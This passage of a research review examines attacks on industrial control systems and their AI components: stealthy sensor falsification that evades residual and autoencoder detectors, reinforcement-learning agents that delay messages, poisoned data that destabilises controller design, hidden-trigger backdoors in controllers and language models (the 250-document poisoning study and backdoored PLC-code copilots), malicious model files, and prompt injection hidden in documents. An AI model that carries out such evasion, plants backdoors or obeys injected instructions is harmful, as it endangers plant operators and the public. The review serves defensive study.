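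The researchers then visited a working bioresearch facility, where one sensor controls the fans and another feeds a monitor that raises an alarm. For safety reasons, the facility did not let them interfere with the controlling sensor, so they disturbed the monitoring one. Its reading went from about 7 or 8 Pa below the corridor's pressure to 0.12 Pa above it. The room's real pressure presumably did not change, because the fans do not use that sensor.

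The disturbed sensor read too high. If the fans had relied on it, the controller would have lowered the room's pressure further, which Barua and colleagues acknowledge is good for containment. Their on-site experiment therefore demonstrated a false alarm.

The dangerous case rests on the same calculation as the tank with a biased level sensor. If the setpoint is −2.5 Pa and the sensor reads 8 Pa too low, the room settles at +5.5 Pa and air flows out into the corridor. Facility staff told the researchers that the controlling sensor would have responded like the monitoring one. That is plausible, but it is only evidence about the sensor, and the study includes no room whose airflow reversed.

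A real room would probably not follow the calculation exactly. The calculation assumes that the fans can deliver any flow the controller commands, but real fans have limits, and a designer can interlock the supply with the exhaust. A false pressure reading should have much less effect on containment rooms that hold a fixed difference between measured exhaust and supply airflow. Fans also respond slowly, so the bias would have to last. In a facility with separate sensors for control and monitoring, the monitor would sound an alarm unless the attacker had corrupted both sets.

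The attacker also needs access to a building that restricts entry, because the sound source had to be within centimetres of the sensor's opening. Barua and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need to know about the room beforehand. The attacker would also get no feedback on the room's pressure.

Most of the proposed remedies reduce the sensor's accuracy to some degree. A sampling tube longer than 7 metres or a foam-lined box around the opening damps the sound but also makes the sensor less sensitive, which is a problem when the whole margin may be 2.5 Pa. An electronic filter that removes rapid variations reduces accuracy less, because room pressure changes slowly. Manufacturers don't build in a strong enough filter because they sell the same sensors for uses where rapid changes matter. The researchers also suggest keeping loudspeakers at least 3 metres away and holding rooms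 at 20 Pa or more below the corridor. They don't quantify the drawbacks of the lower pressure, which would require more extraction and make doors harder to open.

### Measuring damage when no alarm sounds

The containment room's monitor compares its reading with a fixed limit. A detector that also uses physics to predict the reading should catch subtler attacks. For years, researchers graded such detectors by the share of attacks they caught. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that this measure is flawed.

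The experiments mainly used a room-sized water-treatment plant with six stages and 12 PLCs, the layout of the SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) testbed in Singapore. The researchers intercepted traffic between a PLC and its field devices, where they could alter both readings and commands. In one stage, a pump doses acid to hold the water near pH 7. Water below pH 5 damages the filter membranes downstream.

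They compared two tests on the residual. The simpler one raises an alarm whenever a single residual *r* exceeds a threshold. The other keeps a running sum,

*Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)*

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds its threshold. The allowance *δ* keeps the sum near zero in normal operation, while a persistent deviation makes it grow. When the researchers falsified the pH reading crudely, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore its off command and report that it had obeyed, only the running sum did. It also caught every random attack they tried, for a detection rate of 100%.

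Urbina and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays just below that threshold. Every detector has a 0% detection rate against this attacker by definition, so the rate can't be used to compare detectors. They instead measured how far an undetected attacker can push the process per unit of time, and how long the plant runs on average between false alarms. A good detector keeps the deviation small without frequent false alarms.

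The running sum does better on this measure because the attacker can use up its threshold only once, and after that can add an error of no more than *δ* per step. The single-reading test lets the attacker add an error of nearly the full threshold at every step.

The quality of the detector's model mattered too. An undetected attacker could bring the water below pH 5 in under three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the acid dosing, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. No model prevented this indefinitely, so the detector only delayed the attack, which gave someone or something else time to react.

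In another stage, the researchers attacked a tank that overflows 0.3 metres above its high-level mark. They made the reading rise more slowly than the water in 20 undetected attacks that averaged 40 minutes. The single-reading test let the tank overflow unless its threshold was tight enough to cause many false alarms. The running sum prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, or eight or nine a day for a single tank. That rate is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, long enough for only about three false alarms.

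False commands were harder to hide than false readings, because the attacker has to predict how the plant will respond. In simulations, a controller with an integral term, such as PID, could limit the damage from a hidden false command. Replacing a PID loop with a learned controller may therefore change how much damage an undetected attacker can do, even if the detector stays the same.

### Learned detectors against an attacker who adapts

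Writing equations for a whole plant is slow, so many researchers instead train a neural network on readings from normal operation. A common design, the autoencoder, compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unusual combinations badly because it was trained only on normal ones, and a large reconstruction error over some period triggers an alarm.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested how easily an attacker can fool this design. They used data from BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution network with 43 variables, and WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The WADI data they used came from 82 sensors and covered 14 days of normal operation and two days containing 15 attacks.

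The attacker falsifies data passing from the PLCs to the SCADA software that feeds the detector. The false data hide another attack that is already under way. They do not affect the flow of water, because the PLCs still receive the true readings. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of moments under attack that it flags.

| What the attacker does | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0.60 | 0.68 |
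| Replays old readings for every sensor | 0 | 0.07 |
| Alters any sensor, knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Alters any sensor, not knowing the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Alters one PLC's sensors, knowing the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Alters one PLC's sensors, not knowing the detector | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Sees and alters only one PLC's sensors, not knowing the detector | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Altering 4 of WADI's 82 sensors cut the detector's recall to 0.12. Knowledge of the detector helped, but an attacker without it could train a second autoencoder to make abnormal readings look normal. For WADI, 16 hours of recorded normal operation were enough to train it. The same method worked against two other kinds of neural network, so switching to another kind offers little protection.

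When the attacker replayed old readings from every sensor, the attack was nearly undetectable, in line with the theory. But when the attacker could replay only some of the sensors in the simulated network, the detector's average recall was higher than its original value until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. The autoencoder had learned how the readings should fit together, so it could detect that the old readings contradicted the live ones. Keeping even a few sensors on a separate path therefore helps the defender.

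Before any evasion, the detector classified about 97% of moments in WADI correctly, and 77% of the moments it flagged were real attacks. But the 77% depends on how common attacks are in the test data, and in WADI they are very common. If a real plant were under attack for one hour in a year, and the detector kept its recall of 0.68 and its false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than 1 in 100 of the moments it flagged would be real attacks. This is why Urbina's group report the time between false alarms instead of a percentage.

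### An attacker that learns to delay messages

More recent experiments automate the attacks. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which a commercial PLC mixes liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank. The testbed also includes industrial network equipment and five neural-network detectors. They trained two reinforcement-learning agents in simulation to interfere with the process, then tested the agents on the physical equipment.

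The agents delayed genuine messages between the PLC and the valves and level meters without changing any values, so the right command arrived at the wrong time. Every delayed message would pass a check that it is authentic and unaltered, so an operator who protects only the content of messages would miss the attack. The definitions of false data and false commands do not quite cover this case.

When an attacker delayed messages at random, the five detectors had a recall between 0.84 and 0.99. The table shows the results for the trained agents when they used the more cautious of their two strategies.

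| What the attacker knows about the detectors | Recall across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing about their design or inputs | 0.69–0.70 |
| Part of the design | 0.28–0.37 |
| Everything | 0.001 or less |

The top row isn't reassuring, because only about 51% of those alarms were correct. If attacks made up half of the test data, random alarms would be correct about as often. When they compare designs, Pasikhani and colleagues also give an average recall of 6.3% for the trained agents, which doesn't fit the top row. Citing the recall for a stated level of knowledge is safer than citing that average.

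The physical damage was modest. Across 100 runs, the cautious strategy put the process 3% off its setpoint, while a more aggressive strategy put it 9% off at a greater risk of detection. In the tank with a setpoint of 60%, a 3% error would mean a level of about 62%, well short of the safety switch, but for a drug manufacturer a 3% error in a mixture could be serious. In separate validation runs, the cautious strategy also increased the number of valve operations by about 8%, which wears out equipment, and cut throughput by about 4%.

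Pasikhani's group expect such attacks to work best in batch processes, where buffers and ordinary variability hide small delays, and less well in tightly timed safety loops. They left out detectors that check fixed physical rules, although they propose a similar defence themselves. It sets limits in the PLC on how far the process may lag behind a command, and they describe it as needing few resources and being easy to interpret. Testing the agents against those limits would have been useful.

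*Baiting AI* tested adversarial training, in which the detector learns from the attacks that fooled it. Erba's group had ruled this out for autoencoders, which train only on normal data, but the detectors in *Baiting AI* train on labelled attacks, so they can use it. After 100 rounds, the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, improved by roughly 9% to 14% against an attacker with no inside knowledge using the aggressive strategy. The scores had started at about 0.59, so even if those gains are percentage points, the detectors stayed below 0.75.

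### Attacks learned from recordings alone

The attacker in *Baiting AI* was most dangerous when it knew the detector. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) reports an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector or of the system's equations. A neural network learns from recordings of normal operation how much it can falsify a sensor's readings without them looking abnormal. In a simulated electric car, the attack caused a lane departure of 2.51 metres and evaded five detectors. On a truck test rig with real hardware in the loop, it made the speed deviate by about 8 km/h.

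Vehicles are not process plant, but part of the accompanying theory applies directly to a tank. Suppose that the attacker holds the residual at a small constant offset *d* instead of introducing a sudden bias that soon fades from view. If the inflow and outflow do not depend on the level, nothing pulls the estimate back. After *k* steps its error has grown to

*K · d · k*

where *K* is the filter's correction gain. With *K* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 points and one step a minute, the estimate is 30 points wrong after ten hours. If the residual normally varies by about one point, its average square rises only from 1 to 1.01.

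Ud din and colleagues claim stealth only against detectors that score the size of the residual and ignore its sign. Averaging the signed residual over the same ten hours would give a mean about 2.4 standard errors from zero, if the noise is independent from one minute to the next. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, and it takes very little computation. An occasional comparison with a separate level gauge would settle whether there is an attack.

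Their attacker still has considerable advantages. It can read and overwrite messages on the vehicle's network, it has long recordings of undisturbed operation, and conditions during the attack match those in the recordings. Conditions would not match at a chemical plant whose feedstock or weather had changed since the recording.

### When the controller is a learned model

These experiments use AI to detect attacks or carry them out. None tests a learned controller running a process on corrupted sensor readings, so they don't measure how much performance or safety margin a controller like Yokkaichi's would lose.

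Pasikhani and colleagues review attacks on reinforcement learning that falsify what an agent observes. Some aim to lower the agent's total reward, and others aim to steer it into a particular harmful state. Some interfere only at critical moments. A controller that copes well with random sensor noise could still fail under such an attack, because random noise rarely shifts the readings in the worst direction at the worst time.

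A learned controller would not necessarily do worse than PID. The proportional part of a PID controller responds to a bias *b* in a sensor reading by changing its output by *K₁b* in every state of the process, and an engineer can read the constant off the settings. A neural network may barely react in one state and react sharply in another. But PID's integral term, which helps against false commands, worsens the effect of a false reading, because it keeps correcting until the true level is off by the full bias. A model that uses many readings might partly compensate for a false one, though it might also spread the error to a valve unrelated to the false sensor.

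Before handing over control, an operator could use the simulator on which the supplier trained the model to feed it biased, delayed and frozen readings, first from one sensor and then from several. The operator could then compare the model with the conventional controller on how far the true process goes outside its limits at its worst and how long it takes to get there. Retraining changes how the model responds, so each new version needs its own test. Fixed limits outside the model, like those at Yokkaichi, cap each output, but they don't stop a series of permitted outputs from pushing the process in the wrong direction.

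### What testbeds leave out

The experiments differ in what they give the attacker at the start and in what they actually moved.

| Study | Plant | What the attacker starts with | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barua and colleagues | Working containment room | A sound source beside the sensor's opening | The monitor's reading |
| Urbina and colleagues | Six-stage water plant | The link between a PLC and its field devices, and full knowledge of the detector | Water level and pH |
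| Erba and colleagues | Water-distribution testbed and simulation | The link between the PLCs and SCADA | Only the detector's picture |
| Pasikhani and colleagues | Liquid-mixing testbed | The link between the PLC and its field devices | The mixture |
| ud din and colleagues | Simulated car and truck test rig | Power to read and overwrite network messages | Simulated lane position and truck speed |

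In each of these experiments, the attacker starts with access that would take real effort to get. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a recall of 0.12 is therefore not the probability that someone can attack a plant unnoticed. An operator has to estimate separately how hard it is to reach the link in question.

An intruder at an AI supplier could find far more data than these attackers needed. Sixteen hours of recordings were enough to attack WADI, while Yokogawa's customers send the company two years of process history.

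Urbina's group also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of traffic at a working US water facility with over 100 PLCs. About 91.5% of the signals never changed, and only 3.2% varied continuously. Data from working plants are the best source for false-alarm rates, but researchers can't attack a working water supply to measure the damage. They can attack a simulation, but it gives less reliable false-alarm rates. Testbeds are a compromise, though even there the group couldn't try hidden attacks on the pumps, because switching the pumps on and off fast enough would have broken them.

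False alarms become more frequent as a plant adds detectors. If each of 100 tanks had a detector like the one that prevented the spill, which raised a false alarm every 170 minutes, the control room would get a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

None of these studies measured how operators respond. The operators at Yokkaichi noticed when the AI moved the valves in unfamiliar ways, so people may well catch an attack that a detector misses. Someone passing the water tank might also see the water during a 40-minute attack. But operators may equally dismiss a true alarm after a day of false ones.

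## Experiments on changing the AI model

In the experiments described so far, the attacker falsified the controller's inputs or outputs without changing the controller itself. An attacker who changes the model may never need access to the plant's network, because the operator installs the model and gives it control of the valves. The operator's best chance to catch the change is acceptance testing, the trials a new controller must pass before it takes over. Some trials run in a simulator and others on the real plant, and a changed model that passes one kind may fail the other.

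### A controller designed from poisoned data

Engineers can design a controller directly from recordings of how a plant responds, without working out its equations. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, prove that someone who can rewrite such a recording can ensure that the resulting controller destabilizes the plant. The attacker doesn't need to know the plant's equations or the engineer's design method.

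A simplified tank shows how this works. Let *x* be the level's deviation from its setpoint, and let the controller respond in proportion to it. From one minute to the next,

*xₖ₊₁ = (a + c)xₖ*

where *a* describes the tank's own behaviour and *c* is the controller's contribution. The deviation dies out if *a + c* lies between −1 and 1. Left alone, this tank keeps its level, so *a* = 1. An engineer who knows this can choose *c* = −1, which removes any deviation in one step.

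Suppose the engineer has to estimate *a* from a recording, and an attacker has rewritten the recording so that *a* appears to be −1. The engineer chooses *c* = 1, which would again remove any deviation in one step if *a* were −1. On the real tank, *a + c* is 2, so the deviation doubles every minute. A level of 61%, one point above the setpoint, reaches 92% after five minutes because the controller closes the drain as the water rises.

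The attacker has shifted *a* by 2, which is just large enough to guarantee success. The safe values run from −1 to 1, so a shift of 2 moves every one of them out of that range, whichever *c* the engineer picked. Digge and colleagues prove the same for plants with many interacting quantities. After a smaller shift of this kind, some controllers that look stable on the poisoned data really are stable, so the attacker can't be sure of the result.

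The proof assumes a linear plant, sensors that measure every quantity in its state, and a controller that multiplies those quantities by fixed constants. The attacker can rewrite all the recorded state data but does not change the recorded commands. Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated batch reactor with four state quantities and two inputs, using recordings of 15 time steps. The design software reported that the controller was stable, but the reactor then diverged. This also happened when the recordings contained moderate noise.

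But a shift of 2 is a large falsification. When the researchers made the false readings form a continuous history, the readings grew exponentially and were far larger than the true ones within a few steps. Digge's group describe the attack as difficult to detect because the false history fits the equations of a plant that could exist. An automatic consistency check would accept it, but an engineer who knows the reactor's normal range probably would not. The researchers expect that an attack aimed at the plant's least stable behaviour could succeed with a much smaller change.

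Acceptance testing would catch this attack only if it were done on the real plant. A simulator built from the poisoned recording reproduces the false behaviour, so the controller performs perfectly in it. On the real tank, the failure would show within minutes. In a review like the one at Yokkaichi, somebody would surely have questioned advice to close a drain while the level was rising. The theorem doesn't cover Yokkaichi's own controller, because that controller uses reinforcement learning.

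### Falsified data that pass a check

Testing a recording before using it can miss some falsifications. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examines a common test that scores how badly the best-fitting linear model explains the data. It identifies which falsifications, within a broad class, leave the score unchanged on any recording. The simplest example reverses the sign of every deviation, so that in the tank's recording, opening the drain would seem to raise the level. A linear model fits the falsified data as well as it fit the original, so the score stays the same, but the resulting controller pushes the level the wrong way.

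The table gives results for a simulated suspension system with four state variables. Growth per step is the long-run factor by which a deviation grows at each step, so a value above 1 means the system is unstable.

| Falsification of the recording | Growth per step | Anomaly score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.924 | 0 | 0 |
| Random errors | 0.948 | 60,200 | 16.4 |
| Earlier attack method, small change | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
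| Earlier attack method, large change | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| Score-preserving attack | 2.674 | Practically 0 | 23.2 |
| Score-preserving attack, kept closer to the true data | 0.990 | Practically 0 | 9.0 |

Large random errors barely harmed the controller, so messy data are less dangerous to a plant than data somebody has carefully altered. The results also support using two kinds of check, because the small change that destabilised the system produced a high score, while the attack that did not show up in the score had to alter the data a great deal. When Tsuboi and colleagues limited that second attack to a change of 9.0, the system remained stable.

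Their attacker has to know the true model of the plant, while Digge's attacker does not. The theorem also assumes that the engineer has no prior knowledge of how commands affect the plant, but real engineers usually have some. Anyone who knows that opening a drain lowers the level can immediately reject the sign-reversed recording, and software could do the same check for every valve.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that, without such outside knowledge, no test of the recording can reliably detect poisoning if the attacker can rewrite even one sensor's stored data. Suppose a recording contains readings from two level gauges, and the second always shows half the value of the first. The second gauge may have a different scale, or somebody may have halved its readings. The file would be the same in both cases, so no test of it could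 tell them apart.

Adding sensors doesn't help here because an engineer who designs directly from data doesn't know how each sensor relates to the plant's state. Fawzi and colleagues showed that enough uncompromised sensors can correct for false readings, but their result requires the defender to have that knowledge.

Shinohara and colleagues therefore propose that operators keep the commands and some of the sensor records in protected storage. The controller starts with the protected records alone. After the plant has run for a while, the controller uses fresh readings to reconstruct the other records, then goes back to using all the sensors. They demonstrated this on a simulated inverted pendulum. The method assumes that the fresh readings have not been falsified and that the protected sensors are enough to determine the plant's state.

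A plant that sends its process history to a supplier could apply the same idea by keeping a protected copy. Engineers could then test the model the supplier returns against data that an intruder there could not have altered.

### Controllers with a hidden trigger

The controllers above fail as soon as they run, but a controller with a backdoor can work well for years. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in PID controllers and in linear-quadratic regulators (LQR), another standard type, by altering part of the data that software used to tune the controllers' constants.

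Every control loop amplifies some input frequencies more than others. The altered data led the software to choose constants that strongly amplify one frequency while keeping the loop stable. The trigger is a physical disturbance at that frequency. No neural network is involved, so a plant with data-tuned PID loops but no AI controller could also have this problem.

Burbano and colleagues tested the backdoors in a driving simulator, on cruise control that maintains a car's distance from the one ahead. The car crashed in every run with the strongest trigger, and with weaker triggers it crashed in 33% of runs under PID control and 78% under LQR. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes when the constants came from clean data. In a lane-keeping test, the car under PID control moved into the next lane by 62% of its width. The team also ran experiments on small robotic vehicles, but not on process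 equipment.

These controllers would pass ordinary acceptance tests, because the attack discards any set of constants that makes the loop unstable. An automated tool that searched for dangerous manoeuvres found one crash in 30 trials, and a tester who attributed the crash to bad luck would have approved the controller.

A better test for PID is to calculate how strongly the loop amplifies each frequency, which an engineer can do with a trustworthy model of the plant. An unusual peak should stand out. One defence that Burbano's group propose for LQR is to limit the worst-case amplification during tuning. With this limit, the attacker could not cause a crash in their simulations.

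The attack would probably be harder to carry out on a tank, because a large volume of liquid smooths out quick disturbances. The attacker would therefore have to impose a slow rhythm on the plant or its sensors for a long time. The independent switch at 90% would still cut off the inflow.

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses only a simulator to design a control policy and its trigger together. MDPs (Markov decision processes) are the step-by-step decision problems that reinforcement learning solves. The resulting controller is designed to pass acceptance testing, because it performs close to the best possible level whenever the trigger is absent. More trials would reveal the backdoor only if one of them contained the trigger. The evidence comes from a case study of a decision problem, not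 from tests on a physical plant.

A backdoor can also enter through a world model, a learned simulator in which a controller trains or plans its moves. *When the World Lies* (2026) covers such backdoors on simulated tasks and includes a control experiment in which controllers built on clean world models received the trigger. A walking robot scored 940 with and without it, but success at a reaching task fell from 81% to 52%, although the controller didn't move towards the attacker's chosen action. A clean controller can evidently do badly on strange input, so a bad result doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

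Operators can sometimes compare a learned controller with a conventional one. The robot in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), for example, uses a neural network that learned to imitate a conventional controller. Its operator could give both controllers the same readings and investigate any large disagreement. The paper also cites researchers who hid backdoors in industrial anomaly detectors, so a plant should test a new detector as carefully as a new controller.

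### Why 250 documents can poison a language model

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can inspect, much of it from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment measuring how much of that text an attacker would have to supply to poison a model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models for the experiment, which was the largest of its kind at the time.

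Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. After training on 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and normal text otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents still worked, even at 0.00016% of its training data.

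The number does not transfer to a plant controller. Anyone can put a page on the web, but an attacker has to break in to reach a plant's process history. A language model also has billions of parameters and can store a rare special case without disturbing the rest. The controller in Digge's batch reactor has eight constants, and all the data help determine each of them, so a few false records among many accurate ones would usually have little effect. Digge's attacker rewrote nearly the entire record of the state. A neural-network controller falls somewhere in between, and neither experiment shows how many false records would poison one.

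The study is also limited to text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. Even with these limits, the study shows that the percentage of clean data is a poor measure of safety. A supplier who promises that 99.99% of its training data comes from trusted sources has not ruled out a backdoor.

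In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, An, Xiaoxia and colleagues (2026) poisoned several language models that write code for PLCs, which control industrial equipment. When a trigger appeared in an engineer's request, the models produced malicious code in 83% of cases on average. This code was more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless code, and it passed the quality checks. The experiment did not measure the code's effect on a plant.

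The engineer can at least test the code that such a model has written. Code in the PLC doesn't change when the language model does, so the plant can try it on a simulator or a test rig before using it. The quality checks in the experiment evidently could not replace this testing, which has to include the rare conditions in which a hidden instruction might take effect.

### Malicious files and altered weights

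The file a supplier uses to deliver an AI model can be dangerous regardless of what the model does. Files in Pickle, a common format for AI models, can contain code that runs when a computer opens them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that in early 2024, researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models that used this weakness and were hosted on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models.

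Scanners catch only some of these files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. Their code would have given an outsider control of the computer that opened them. CNCF's *nullifAI* records that Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of learning about them, and that the scanner's developers improved it to recognise the trick. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a trial of a new method than a full attack. The problem has since grown. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-ons for AI agents.

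The known cases involve ordinary computers, and there is no account of a plant loading such a file. At a plant, the consequence would depend on which computer opened the file. A station like the one at Yokkaichi can write to valves, so an intruder could use it to send false commands without altering the model.

Testing the model's behaviour would come too late, because the code runs before the first test begins. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, recommend opening new models in an isolated environment and checking their digital signatures. A signature proves that the file is the one the supplier sent, so it offers little protection if an attacker had already compromised the supplier.

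The supporting software needs the same care. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package with the same name as a component used by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Installers downloaded the malicious package instead, and it sent users' files to the attackers. Updating software doesn't always remove such risks. Keras, another AI library, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code in model files, but Smith and Ingram warn that Keras still accepts files in an older format without that protection.

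Someone with access to the file can also edit the weights, the numbers inside a neural network, without any training data. Smith and Ingram describe a subtler attack that uses compression. Suppliers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 so that the model fits on a small computer. Experiments on language models and on models that recognise objects in images have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that misbehaves only after someone compresses it. An acceptance test on the supplier's full-precision version would miss this, so the operator has to test the compressed version on the kind of computer that will run it.

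Weights can also change after installation, through faulty memory or deliberate interference with the hardware. If a computer stores the weight 0.5 as a 32-bit number and a single bit flips, the weight may change by less than a ten-millionth, or it may become roughly 10³⁸. In an 8-bit whole number, one flipped bit changes the value by at most 128, half of the range. Compressing weights to 8-bit whole numbers therefore limits the harm from a memory fault, even though attackers can exploit it.

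An acceptance test cannot catch a fault that later occurs in the running model, and the file on disk will still match its signature. An operator could regularly feed the running model a fixed set of readings and compare its outputs with those recorded at approval. This should reveal a grossly wrong weight, though perhaps not one that affects the outputs only in rare conditions.

### Instructions hidden in documents

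A language model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read, such as an email or a maintenance report. The model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should follow. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, but the model may follow the hidden instruction while it is processing the document.

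Smith and Ingram give two examples of how connecting a language model to other systems lets text trigger actions. Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, had a weakness: the documents guiding its answers could cause it to leak data. LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software, had a flaw that let attackers run code of their choice. These examples come from office and web software. To affect a plant in the same way, an attacker would need an assistant with permission to change something physical.

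Most plants don't yet let their AI assistants enter setpoints, since language models typically stay on the business network. If an assistant could both read shift reports and enter setpoints, a sentence hidden in a contractor's report could make it send a false command from an authorised account, and the residual test would miss it.

An acceptance test can cover the assistant's permissions, because the list of variables its account can write to is finite, but it can't cover every sentence that somebody might write later. If the account can only read, an injected instruction may still produce bad advice but can't move a valve. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting automation in all such systems. For a plant, that means deciding which actions always need a person's approval and checking that the assistant can't take them alone.

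### When the provider updates the model

The last kind of change can happen without an attacker. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can retrain it, compress it or change the standing instructions that come before every request, while keeping the same product name. Any of these changes could improve the model for most customers and still alter how it handles one plant's unusual situation. To the operator, this is an unauthorised model change even if the provider announces it.

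Souly and colleagues measured how ordinary training can alter behaviour it doesn't target. They planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters that made it switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text only. The backdoor gradually weakened, but at different speeds depending on how they had planted it, and one version that faded faster at first was later stronger than another. This side effect was welcome, but a behaviour that an operator had tested and relied on could fade in the same way. The experiment used an openly available model and only text, so it doesn't show how often commercial updates cause such changes.

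Test results apply only to the version of the model that the operator tested, so an update invalidates them. If a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of such cases, but that figure does not apply to the updated version. If the new version fails in 2% of cases, a check of 50 trials would miss the problem about 36% of the time, and the operator would need about 150 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

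Average scores can also hide important changes in a model. If start-up conditions make up one in a thousand of a provider's test cases, a model that begins to fail in all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points overall. Smith and Ingram note that compression may slightly reduce accuracy, and a provider could reasonably consider such a loss negligible even though it could mean that the model fails every time a plant's equipment starts.

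A model file on the plant's own computer changes only when somebody replaces or alters it. The operator can record a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, and repeat the acceptance test whenever the fingerprint changes. With a hosted model, the operator usually can't examine the file and has to rely on the provider to identify the version. Different answers don't prove that the model has changed, because language models often word the same answer differently from one request to the next. Unless the provider gives notice, the operator may not learn of a change until the model handles a situation differently.

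## Recorded attacks on industrial plants and attackers' use of AI

Attacks that disturb a working plant are rare, and most have been much cruder than those in the experiments. Attackers usually got into a control system through a remote connection with a weak or default password, then sent commands that the equipment carried out. They seldom had a detector to evade. Two of the oldest known cases, Stuxnet and fast16, were far more elaborate, because the attackers also falsified the numbers that engineers would have used to notice the problem.

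### How many attacks have a physical effect

The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 deliberate attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Peterson (2026), an industrial security commentator, calls the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

This count treats lost production as a physical effect, even if the attack never touched OT. Most cases are ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's computers and demand payment. The most expensive attack, apparently also ransomware, closed Jaguar Land Rover's UK factories for more than a month. The list also includes a container ship that ran aground because of GPS jamming, and Russian meat plants that stopped because a system for tracking animal products was down. Only 14 of the attacks came from states or hacktivists (people who break into computers for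 a political cause). These groups usually intend the physical effect, whereas many ransomware groups only want money.

Nobody knows how many of the 57 attacks reached a control system, because 65% of the public reports don't explain how the attack affected operations. In earlier years, attackers compromised OT directly in roughly 30% of cases. The same share in 2025 would mean about 17 attacks, but Ginter and colleagues consider the new data too limited for such a breakdown.

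The count also comes from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Ginter is a vice president of Waterfall Security Solutions, which makes hardware for separating plant networks from other networks. The report recommends that kind of hardware and predicts that attacks will increase again in 2026 and 2027. However, it opens with a 25% decline, which does little to promote the company's products, and it lists every incident so that readers can check the count. Peterson praises the report for both.

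Undercounting is probably the bigger problem, since the list includes only publicly disclosed incidents. Ginter and colleagues classed the Polish energy attacks of December 2025 as a near miss and left them out because power and heat kept flowing. In August 2026, investigators disclosed that one of the attacks had stopped a steam turbine, which seems to meet the report's criteria. The plant's staff had at first blamed a contractor. Even a complete count would not give an operator the probability of an attack, because nobody knows how many plants were exposed to one.

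### False readings and false commands together

Stuxnet is still the best-known attack that combined physical sabotage with deception. According to HackingPassion, the malware drove uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran past their mechanical limits while deceiving the monitoring software. The control network had no direct internet connection, but the malware could reach such networks on USB drives. It eventually spread far beyond Iran, which led to its discovery in 2010. Researchers at the security company Symantec and the German engineer Ralph Langner then worked out its purpose from the code. Iran never published a full account of the damage, but estimates often put the number of destroyed centrifuges at about 1,000.

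A cruder campaign in 2026 also falsified what operators saw. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been attacking controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March. The attackers used the manufacturers' own configuration software to connect to controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, so they did not need a software flaw. The FBI found that they had copied project files and manipulated the data on operators' screens.

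False data on a screen mislead people but not necessarily the controller, as in the water-distribution experiments by Erba and colleagues. An AI controller may be less protected from such data than a PLC. At Yokkaichi the model gets its readings through the DCS, so anyone who falsified them there could mislead both the model and the operators.

### False commands on their own

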